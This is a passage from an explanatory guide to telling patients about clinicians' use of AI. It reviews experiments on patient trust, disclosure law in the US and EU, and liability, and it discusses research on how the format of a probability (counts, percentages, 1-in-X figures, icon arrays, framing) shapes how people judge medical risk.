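In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,030 American adults to see advertisements for invented family doctors who either used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy or never did. People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion.

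The differences were clear but modest. The statement about AI accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in ratings of warmth, 5% for competence and 7% for willingness to book. The doctor's age, sex and race did not reliably change the penalty. Participants under 45 penalized AI use more than older participants did, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The comparison probably makes disclosure look more harmful than it is. Few doctors could truthfully promise never to use AI, so most must choose between disclosing it and saying nothing. Some of the same researchers tested that choice in 2025. According to Becker's ASC's *Physician AI use weakens patient trust*, they showed 1,276 adults advertisements that mentioned administrative, diagnostic or therapeutic AI, or did not mention AI. Disclosure still lowered ratings, but Patient Care's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception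 of Physicians Who Use AI* quotes the researchers as calling the effects "relatively small", especially for administrative uses. An advertisement also gives people almost nothing else to judge a doctor by. Neither experiment measured how patients react when they later discover that a doctor used AI without telling them, so the harm from saying nothing is unknown.

Clinicians may also keep quiet about using AI because it could lower their colleagues' opinion of them. *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an experiment with 276 clinicians. They rated doctors who avoided AI highest, followed by those who used it only to verify their own judgment, and then those who relied on it as their main tool.

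Patients make a similar distinction. For *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in Germany in which people imagined being patients in four eye consultations. In the first, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features in the eye images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust fell from 5.28 without AI to 5.00 on a seven-point scale when the AI suggested a diagnosis, but highlighting alone did not lower it. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and several said the doctor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion.

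The second experiment tested that idea with 570 people. The doctor looked at the AI output either together with the images or only after making an independent assessment.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Saw AI highlighting together with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Assessed the images first, then saw AI highlighting | 5.54 | 5.84 |
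| Saw an AI diagnosis together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Assessed the images first, then saw an AI diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the doctor judged first, an AI diagnosis no longer reduced trust. Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest this may be because every imagined patient had a worrying result that called for action. The participants were mostly students in their twenties imagining eye diseases that mainly affect older people, so the size of the effect may well differ among real patients.

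A doctor who examined the scan before looking at the program's reading has a good reason to tell the patient, "I examined your scan myself and then compared my reading with the program's." Cynthia's nurse can't say this, because the score prompted the conversation, but can still say what happened after the score appeared, such as a chart review or a call to the obstetrician.

### A trial of what to say

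Only one randomized trial here tested a spoken explanation of AI on actual patients. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, recruited 120 adults awaiting planned surgery at a hospital in Ağrı, Turkey. Half had a 5- to 7-minute talk with a nurse about AI, while the other half had a talk of similar length about routine preparation for surgery. Six nurses each gave both kinds of talk to equal numbers of patients.

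The talk about AI had five elements:

- AI may support health professionals but does not replace them.
- The care team remains responsible for clinical decisions.
- Information from or about AI may be general, uncertain or a matter of probability.
- A professional has to interpret it in light of the patient's own condition.
- The patient is welcome to ask questions.

The script also barred nurses from implying that AI decides a patient's care, that it is always accurate, or that its output applies to an individual without a clinician's interpretation. Three people who had been through surgery reviewed the materials beforehand and helped remove technical and promotional wording.

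Shortly before surgery, patients who had heard about AI scored 9.28 for anxiety on a scale from 4 to 20, and the others scored 12.48. The patients who had heard about AI had started out slightly calmer. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 2.56 points (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 2.87), which was still more than the 2 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter. They also scored higher for perceived control, meaning how far they felt able to understand what was happening and ask about it (25.83 against 22.62 on a scale from 8 to 40). Immediately after the talk, they had more trust in the clinical team (16.20 against 12.43) and less uncertainty about AI (7.33 against 11.70), both on scales from 4 to 20.

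These are very large effects for a talk of a few minutes. Anxiety fell by at least 2 points in 48 of the 60 patients who heard about AI and in 1 of the other 60. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen note that other kinds of psychological preparation for surgery usually achieve less, and they think the true effect is probably smaller than the one they measured. Patients and nurses knew which talk was which, and patients filled in the questionnaires soon afterwards in the same waiting area. The researchers calculate that a bias of 0.56 points, which they consider entirely plausible, would bring the difference below 2 points. Erasing the effect would take a bias of 2.56 points, which they consider implausible.

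The comparison group may also have been at a disadvantage. Every patient answered a question about AI before the talks, which could have raised a worry that the nurse then addressed in only one group. If a patient in the comparison group asked about AI, the nurse noted the question and waited until after the final questionnaire to answer it. This kept the two talks distinct, but some patients may still have had an unanswered question when their anxiety was measured.

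A more basic limit is that nobody used AI in these patients' care. The nurses explained AI in general, so the trial can't show how patients would react to hearing that a model had flagged them. It also couldn't test whether patients' trust was calibrated, since there was no model whose reliability that trust could match. The trust questions were about the clinical team, and the uncertainty questions measured how unsure patients felt, not whether their beliefs were correct. A patient who wrongly concluded that the hospital had checked every AI tool would have scored as less uncertain, which would have looked like a success.

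The trial is therefore better evidence that nurses can give such a talk in under seven minutes than that the talk improves understanding. The talk's five elements are still a sensible starting point. Cynthia's nurse might say: "A computer program used your health record to estimate your chance of depression after the birth. It doesn't know everything about you, and it can be wrong. I've compared its estimate with what you've told me, and the recommendation I'm going to give you is mine. What would you like to ask me first?" Nobody has tested this wording, and it is honest only if the nurse has made the comparison.

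The same goes for statements about responsibility. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn that clear communication can create trust that an institution has not earned, for example when a hospital has not decided who is responsible for errors that AI contributed to. Their public advisers also raised data privacy, which the talk left out because nurses could not explain it accurately in the time available. A nurse who is asked about privacy should know whom to refer the patient to.

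### When the clinician and the model disagree

Disagreement between a doctor and an AI strains trust more than just telling patients that AI was used. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Penn State University. In it, 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talk therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

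Agreement made the doctor's recommendation more credible. Disagreement made participants see the medical question as less certain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The rise in uncertainty was largest among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

No human doctor took part in the experiment, and little was at stake. It also can't show whether participants were wrong to lose confidence. When two sources of advice conflict, a patient has some reason to be less sure of either, and an explainer should not try to talk them out of that doubt. Disagreement seems to do less damage when patients can ask about it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who had consulted an AI tool themselves rarely sided with it against their doctor.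 Most asked for clarification, reread the AI's answer in light of what the doctor had said, or went to another doctor.

Two of the researchers offer different advice on wording. Cheng Chen suggests that the doctor be indirect and say that one of the tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar suggests pointing out the disagreement and explaining why it might have arisen, for example because the model learned from mostly white, Western patients and this patient is from a different group. Neither reports testing their suggestion. Sundar's is better, because Chen's leaves the patient unaware that the model reached a different conclusion, and a patient who later reads the AI report in an online portal could feel misled. The one risk of Sundar's approach is that a doctor may guess at a reason. If the model is opaque, the doctor should admit that the reason is unknown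 and explain the clinical judgment instead.

Suppose a program flags possible bleeding on a brain scan, and the radiologist thinks the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit. The radiologist could tell the patient: "The program marked this spot as a possible bleed. I've looked at it again, and I think it's calcium, because it has sharp edges and was there on your scan two years ago. In emergency patients, up to half of the alerts from this kind of program are false alarms. A colleague will read the scan this afternoon, and if you get a severe headache or feel confused before then, come straight back." This tells the patient what the program found, why the radiologist disagrees, how often such alerts are wrong, and what safeguards are in place if the radiologist is mistaken. A clinic that doesn't know the error rate should say so instead of giving a figure.

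Doctors need to be just as careful when they are worried but the program finds nothing, because the patient may prefer the reassuring answer. They can say which symptom or finding worries them and whether the program had any information about it.

Doctors also have a legal motive to handle disagreement with AI carefully. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which Bernstein and colleagues, who proposed printing error rates beside AI scores, presented imaginary malpractice cases to mock jurors. In one case, a patient suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed. In the other, a patient died after a radiologist missed lung cancer. When the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both figures were lower when the AI had agreed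 with the radiologist. Fewer jurors blamed the doctor after learning the AI's error rate.

Both cases involve a doctor who turned out to be wrong, so they don't cover the many patients whose doctors correctly ignore a false alarm. Bernstein worries that fear of such verdicts will lead doctors to order unnecessary scans. Assessing a patient independently of the AI may protect doctors as well as reassure patients. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a study in which laypeople judged a radiologist less harshly for rejecting correct AI advice if the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI.

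### What the law requires clinicians to say

In the United States, most rules on telling patients about AI come from the states, which differ on when disclosure is required. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a message about a patient's clinical information written by generative AI must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. No notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas goes further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, which requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients, even though they must also review the AI's work. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure of AI systems that interact with patients by the date of the first service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

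Cynthia's nurse would probably have no duty to disclose the AI under the California law, because a risk score is not a message written by generative AI. In Texas, the clinic would be wise to disclose, since a court could well treat a depression score as diagnostic. State legislatures change these rules often, so a clinic should have a lawyer confirm the current text before writing its policy.

European law deals more with explanation than with notice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions with serious effects that are "based solely on automated processing" (quoted in Post and colleagues). People affected by such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right means in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract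 because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached it.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

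That suggestion would be useful in a clinic, too. Telling a patient that her score would have been 20% without her earlier episode of depression explains more than a list of 32 weights. But she could easily mistake this description of the model's arithmetic for an explanation of what causes her risk.

The GDPR right covers few conversations between doctors and patients because a doctor normally makes the final decision, but the doctor's involvement has to be real. In an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the person who receives it draws strongly on it. A clinic where staff always follow the score could face the same argument.

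The EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a human makes the decision. If an organization uses a high-risk AI system in making a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes systems for sorting emergency patients and for judging eligibility for public health services. Most diagnostic software is not covered, because it is high-risk under a different part of the Act.

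Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation of high-risk systems (Article 86) starts on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern the listed high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, without changing Article 86. The right is hard to use before the definition of "high-risk" applies, so European explainers should check the amended text before telling a patient that the right is available.

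### Whether makers can leave the warning to doctors

None of these laws settles who pays when an AI output harms someone. According to Bettelheim, experts see few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it, or the regulator. A nurse can therefore tell a patient who is making the recommendation and whom to call with a problem, but should not promise anything about liability.

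An existing rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, could shift more of the burden to doctors. Makers of products normally have to warn the people who use them. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states let the maker meet that duty by adequately warning the physician (the "learned intermediary"), who then decides what to tell the patient. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a maker may still be liable for a defective design.

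There is a reasonable case for extending the doctrine to AI. A model's maker has never met the patient and can't know which of the model's limitations matter to her, but her doctor can. A vendor's warning about performance in different populations would mean little to most patients, and a long list of general cautions might scare some away from a useful test. Patients also say they want a clinician between them and the machine, which is consistent with the doctrine.

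The first argument against applying the learned intermediary doctrine to AI is that the doctrine assumes the doctor understands the product well enough to pass on the warning. The GPs described earlier usually did not read the evidence behind the models they used, and vendors often leave out what a doctor would need to know. Doctors choose the drugs they prescribe, but they may have to use an AI system because their hospital bought it and built it into its software. An update can also change how a model performs after the maker has issued its warning. And when a patient reads a score in a portal or gets advice directly from a chatbot, there may be no intermediary. American courts have faced a similar problem with drugs, and some have made exceptions where patients received a product without an individual medical judgment, as in mass vaccination.

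Doctors' organizations are pushing in the other direction. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants to require AI companies to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A complete shield would go too far, because it would also protect a doctor who ignored a clear warning. The case for disclosure is stronger, and it suggests a fair condition for applying the doctrine to AI. A maker should be able to rely on the doctor to warn patients only if it has told the doctor what the model predicts, how often the model is wrong in patients like the doctor's own, and what has changed since the last version.

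## Putting the result into numbers, words and pictures

After telling a listener that a program produced the result, the explainer has to say what the result is. In the worked example, the model flagged 108 of 1,000 people, and 9 of those 108 had the disease. An explainer could tell a flagged person that the risk is about 8%, 8 in 100 or 1 in 12, that it is eight times the average, or that the disease is unlikely. All of these are defensible, but they leave people with different ideas of how worried to be.

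Most of the evidence on these framing effects comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a review of experiments that compared ways of presenting health numbers to the public. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares the review's 1,119 findings from 316 papers with the advice of the International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, whose experts advise on leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. The findings strongly support the advice to use the same denominator throughout and to use icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected people colored in. They also support the warnings against verbal terms, "1 in X" and relative risks. Support is weaker for adding comparisons or labels such as "high risk", and no format is best for every purpose.

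*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) grades the review's evidence on how people react to a single risk. The table applies these grades to the worked example, except in the relative-risk row, which follows Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues.

| What a flagged person hears or sees | Usual effect on judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
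| "About 8%" or "8 in 100" | The two seem equally likely | Strong, though other sources disagree |
| "1 in 12" | Disease seems more likely than at 8% | Strong |
| "Eight times the average risk" | Relative figures sway people more than absolute ones | Strong |
| "Unlikely" | Differs from the number, in a direction that depends on the word | Strong |
| "92 of 100 flagged people are healthy" | Disease seems less likely than with "8 of 100 are sick" | Moderate |
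| Icon array showing all the flagged people | Disease seems less likely than with the number alone | Strong, though 5 of 12 findings showed no difference |

"Strong" means that several credible findings agree, not that the effect is large. Most experiments measured only how likely or worrying a risk seemed just after people read about it. Ancker and colleagues count 282 such findings, compared with 67 about what people did or intended to do.

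### Percentages, counts and "1 in 12"

Writing a risk as "1 in 12" makes it seem larger, even though this looks like the simplest format. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, people judged a risk as more likely or more worrying when they read it as 1 in X. One experiment was about the chance of Down syndrome at different maternal ages, a figure genetic counselors often have to give.

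The effect can also change choices involving small amounts of real money. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (2023), gave 1,039 people £1 each in a series of online experiments. Participants could either give up 5 pence or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". The difference persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better bet on average, but disappeared at 7 pence. So the format affected choices only when the options were close in value.

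Nobody has fully explained the effect. One idea is that a single affected person is easy to imagine. However, a well-known bias works in the opposite direction. When people can win a prize by drawing a red jelly bean, they tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10, perhaps because they notice the first number and neglect the second. This bias should make "8 in 100" seem larger than "1 in 12".

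Sources disagree about whether "8 in 100" also seems larger than "8%". None of the five credible experiments that Ancker and colleagues compared found a significant difference. But *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021), an expert review for IPDAS, cites experiments in which counts seemed larger, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. In a newer experiment, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, 2026) asked 244 people to estimate their own risk of a side effect from each of four invented medicines. For three of the four, people who read counts expected a higher risk than people who read percentages.

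The wording of the counts may explain part of this conflict. When Kube and colleagues stated the chance that a side effect would occur, every count was a 1-in-X figure, from "1 in 10" to "1 in 10,000", so the 1-in-X effect may account for some of their result. It can't account for all of it, because other participants read counts such as "9 in 10" for the chance of having no side effect, and the gap between counts and percentages was not significantly smaller for them.

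Researchers also disagree about whether people understand counts ("X out of 100") or percentages better. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found experiments in which people remembered or identified counts better, others that favored percentages, and one that showed no difference. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review on explaining the risk of broken bones, nevertheless states that "X out of 100 people like you" is consistently easier to understand than a percentage.

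Counts do have one clear advantage, because the explainer has to say who is being counted. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems and thinks something will go wrong in 30–50% of her own sexual encounters. Similarly, a flagged person who hears "an 8% risk" could wonder whether 8% of the organ is diseased or whether the program is wrong 8% of the time. "Of every 100 people the program flags, about 8 have the disease" rules out both readings. A percentage has the same benefit if the explainer says "about 8% of the people the program flags have the disease".

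Whichever format explainers choose, they should round software outputs such as 8.33%, because the extra decimals don't help the listener. In a large experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered whole-number percentages best and had the most trust in figures with no more than one decimal place. More digits also made the risk seem higher.

### Counts or likelihood ratios

Counts are favored partly because they help with a different task, when people have to work out the predictive value themselves. A natural frequency states a risk as counts of people, such as 9 of the 108 people flagged. Some researchers, including Ancker and colleagues, reserve the term for a full set of counts from one group, like those in the worked example. With a full set, the listener only has to add the 9 sick and 99 healthy people who were flagged to get the total of 108.

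The main alternative is the likelihood ratio, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. A flag in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of nine.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a study of 167 medical students and 162 psychology students. The study used an imaginary virus test similar to the worked example. Ten people in 1,000 were infected, and the test was positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990. Every student saw both formats, in random order, and calculated how many people with a positive result were infected, first after one positive test and then after two.

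| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Natural frequencies worked better for one test because the students could read off the two groups of people who tested positive. The most common mistake was to give the test's sensitivity, 8 out of 10, as the answer. For a second test, the students had to turn the counts back into rates and apply those rates to the people who had already tested positive. With a likelihood ratio, they only had to multiply again. In the worked example, a second flag would multiply the odds by nine again, making them 810 to 990, a 45% chance of disease. This holds only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's, so running the same model again on the same record would add nothing.

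Most students failed with either format, so explainers shouldn't ask listeners to do this calculation. Likelihood ratios are also risky to quote to listeners. The students found the ratios harder to understand, yet they rated the same test as more accurate when they read that a positive result raised the odds eightfold. "Eightfold" sounds impressive even when the starting risk is tiny. An explainer who expects a second test can do the multiplication privately and give the listener the result as a count.

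### What people hear in "common" and "unlikely"

Words require no arithmetic, but people attach very different numbers to them. In European medicine leaflets, "common" officially means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent numbers estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

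Yang and colleagues also describe a survey of 1,003 English adults in which 81.2% thought a "common" mild side effect would occur in more than 1 in 10 people, which is above the official range. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials and also found that the usual verbal terms led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

The same risk can be described in very different words. In the worked example, a medicine leaflet would call a risk of 8.3% "common", but a doctor talking about a possible disease would probably call it "unlikely". "Unlikely" also makes people think of the disease being absent, while "a real possibility" makes them think of it being present. Most of the evidence that words lead people to overestimate risk concerns official terms for side effects, so it doesn't show that "unlikely" would frighten a flagged person.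 The word could just as well reassure them too much. For words outside the official scheme, Ancker and colleagues found that people reacted differently to the word than to the number, but not always in the same direction.

Adding a number to the word does not reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a trial with 339 people in which combining words and numbers raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug that the researchers asked about, four of them significantly. Still, people generally prefer numbers, alone or with words, to words alone. But if a language model has written only that a disease is "unlikely", the explainer has no number to give and could only guess at a percentage.

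### Relative risk, comparisons and labels

"Eight times the average risk" doesn't tell the listener whether the risk is large, although it is accurate for the worked example, where the average risk is 1% and a flagged person's risk is 8.3%. With this model, the multiple sounds more alarming when the disease is rarer, even though a flagged person is then less likely to be ill. If only 1 person in 10,000 had the disease, a flagged person would have about nine times the average risk, but that would still be less than 1 in 1,000. If 1 person in 10 had it, a flagged person would have only five times the average risk, but an even chance of being ill.

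Relative figures are nonetheless persuasive. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people responded more strongly to reading that a treatment "cuts the risk in half" than that it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. This evidence concerns differences between risks, such as the effect of a treatment, but it probably also applies to "eight times the average", because that phrase leaves out the starting risk too.

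Stating the absolute difference between two risks seems to make people less worried. In one experiment included by Ancker and colleagues, people imagined learning whether they carried a gene called GSTM1, which affects cancer risk. They worried less when they were told the risks with and without the gene and the difference between them, rather than the two risks alone. Adding the difference didn't change how likely they thought cancer was.

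An explainer could also tell listeners how their risk compares with other people's, but the evidence on the effects of this is mixed. Bonner and colleagues cite an experiment in which women told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose preventive treatment than women told that the same risk was below average. By contrast, Ancker and colleagues found three experiments in which adding the population average did not change people's intentions. Of the 15 findings they collected on how likely or worrying a risk seemed, about half showed an effect.

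In the worked example, a flagged person still needs the average risk to see how much the flag changes their estimated risk. It is safest to give both risks with the same denominator, as about 1 in 100 before the flag and about 8 in 100 after it. The first figure is unavoidably in the 1-in-X format, which could make the starting risk seem somewhat larger than it is.

Comparisons with unrelated dangers are less useful. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chance of something else, such as a car accident, doesn't change how likely a disease seems. However, a medical journal article summarized in Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* recommends putting an unfamiliar number next to one people can relate to.

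Labels affect people more directly. In one experiment, adding the label "positive" or "normal" to a test result strengthened people's reactions in either direction. Labels may also help people tell a 4% risk from a 7% risk, though the evidence is weak. "Flagged" is also a label, and the listener has usually heard it before any number. An explainer can limit its influence by immediately saying what share of flagged people are sick.

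Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about people who suffered an event also make it seem more likely. If a nurse mentions only the last flagged patient who turned out to have cancer, the listener hears a vivid case but doesn't learn that 11 in every 12 flagged people are healthy.

### Icon arrays

An icon array shows sick and healthy people together, so the listener doesn't have to imagine the denominator. This one shows the 108 flagged people in the worked example, with filled circles for the 9 who are sick:

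```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

The empty circles matter because they keep the healthy people visible. There is strong evidence that a picture of only the 9 sick people would make the disease seem more likely. Other design details matter less, but Ancker and colleagues found that people remember human figures better than abstract shapes, and that grouping the affected figures makes it easier to see which of several risks is largest. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* reports no proven benefit from animation.

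The evidence for icon arrays is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Beyond Fracture Probability* says they substantially improve comprehension, even among people who struggle with numbers. But when Ancker and colleagues looked at five experiments that added an icon array to a number, people found or remembered the risk better in two, no better in two and less well in one. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants found icon arrays easier to understand than counts and were better at telling a 20% risk from a 33% risk, but the icons also had a greater emotional impact.

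Adding an icon array to "8 in 100" is a low-risk choice, because strong evidence shows that it doesn't change how likely the event seems. But replacing the number with an icon array often makes the risk seem smaller.

### Counting the sick or the healthy

"92 of every 100 flagged people are healthy" describes the same group as "8 of every 100 are sick", but it sounds like good news. Psychologists call the positive version a gain frame and the negative version a loss frame. Prospect theory is a common explanation for why people respond to them differently. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and react more strongly to losses. Counting the sick makes the listener think about becoming one of them.

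The effect of framing on how likely a bad event seems is less consistent than its fame suggests. Ancker and colleagues found eight credible comparisons. A loss frame made the event seem more likely in four of them and made no difference in the other four. For good events, all 11 findings showed that a gain frame makes the event seem more likely. For example, a treatment seems more likely to work when people hear that it succeeds in 90% of cases than when they hear that it fails in 10%.

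Framing can also change choices. In a classic problem, 600 people are in danger. One option will certainly save 200, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, people are more willing to gamble.

Counselors face the same choice of frame with genetic results. The meta-analysis of prenatal screening described earlier found that about 37% of positive results for trisomy 13 were correct. A counselor can say that 37 in 100 such results are right or that 63 in 100 are false alarms. A woman who hears only the first figure may start preparing for bad news, while one who hears only the second may see little reason for a diagnostic test.

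Drug experiments have tested whether framing changes symptoms as well as judgments. People who expect a side effect sometimes feel it even after taking a placebo (a nocebo effect). Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard negative wording about side effects, 54.5% blamed symptoms on the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version.

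Kube and colleagues did not find such an effect. In their first experiment, people expected more side effects when they read, for example, "1% chance of occurring" instead of "99% chance of not occurring". In two other experiments, they applied a placebo cream to participants' arms and warned them that it might cause itching. Only 11% of 179 people felt itching in one experiment and 17% of 110 in the other, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference. But people who received no warning reported itching about as often as those who did. Since the warning didn't cause itching, these experiments couldn't show whether its wording mattered.

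### Whether any wording is neutral

Critics of nondirectiveness argue that counselors can't avoid influencing people through their wording, and these experiments largely support them. Neutral wording would have to make an 8% risk feel as large as it should, but Ancker and colleagues point out that there is no standard for how large a risk should feel. So an explainer can test whether a listener knows that 8 in 100 flagged people are sick, but not whether the listener is worried by the right amount.

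The usual remedy is to give both frames. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* quotes an earlier IPDAS list that recommended this, with survival and death rates as the example. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* (Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues, 2026) checked 182 websites and brochures from 26 countries and found that only six fully met the standard for presenting both gains and losses. Only 27 adequately explained how accurate the screening test was.

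Giving both frames corrects an omission but doesn't make the explanation neutral, because one frame has to come first and order can matter. In an experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people were more concerned about a drug's side effects when they read about its benefits first. Giving both frames also gives the listener more to absorb. In one experiment on breast cancer treatment, people remembered or found information better when a picture highlighted only survivors than when it highlighted both survivors and deaths, although a repeat of the experiment didn't confirm this.

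Both frames are still worth giving when they fit into one sentence, as in "about 8 have the disease and about 92 don't". Explainers should avoid choosing a format to produce the decision they want. If a nurse thinks a flagged person should have a follow-up test, saying "I recommend the test" is more honest than switching to "1 in 12" to make the risk sound more frightening. The listener can question a recommendation but is unlikely to notice how the choice of denominator affects them.

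### A default wording for the worked example

Very little of this evidence comes from AI outputs. The Making Numbers Meaningful search ended in 2020, and the newer experiments used an imaginary virus test, invented medicines, a placebo cream and a lottery. The findings about numbers probably carry over, because 8 in 100 is the same quantity whether a blood test or a model produced it. How people respond when they have already seen the model's own score is less certain. A patient who has read "0.9" or "high risk" in an online portal may hold on to that first impression. Experiments that show each person only one format can't test whether "8 in 100" would replace it.

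With that caution, a reasonable default for the worked example is: "The program flagged you. Of every 100 people it flags here, about 8 have the disease and about 92 don't. Before the flag, we would have expected about 1 in 100 people like you to have it. I recommend a blood test, which can show whether you do." The explainer can show the icon array at the same time. Nobody has tested this wording as a whole, but it names the people being counted, gives both the number who have the disease and the number who don't, uses 100 as the denominator throughout, and leaves the listener no arithmetic to do.

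If the listener has to compare several risks, percentages may be easier than counts because each is a single number. Bonner and colleagues recommend a simple table of benefits and harms for such comparisons. For risks below 1%, counts out of 1,000 or 10,000 may be clearer than decimals such as 0.1%, if every risk in the conversation has the same denominator.

Some listeners don't want numbers at first, or are too upset to use them. Bonner and colleagues think numbers should always be available but are unsure whether they always need to come first. An explainer could begin with "Most people who get this result turn out to be healthy, but it's worth checking", and then offer the figures. "Most" is vague but true here, and a frightened listener may find it easier to take in than "92 in 100".

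## Saying how uncertain a result is

A flagged person who hears that about 8 of every 100 flagged people have the disease still faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, since nobody can tell yet whether she is among the 8. The other is about the figure itself, since the true number might be 4 or 15. *Discussing uncertainty during cancer genetic counseling about multigene panel testing* (Medendorp, 2021) uses a classification by the physician Paul Han and colleagues that separates these two kinds and adds a third, complexity, as when a test has many possible results.

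Chance and doubt are reduced in different ways. A blood test can show whether this woman is sick, but it gives almost no evidence about whether 8 is the right figure. Following up more flagged patients would make the figure more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether she is sick.

Suppose the clinic got its figure by following up 108 flagged people and finding that 9 were sick. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such studies. Here it runs from about 4 to 15 in 100. If the clinic had followed up 1,080 people and found 90 sick, the interval would shrink to about 7 to 10 in 100, but the best estimate for each flagged person would still be 8 in 100.

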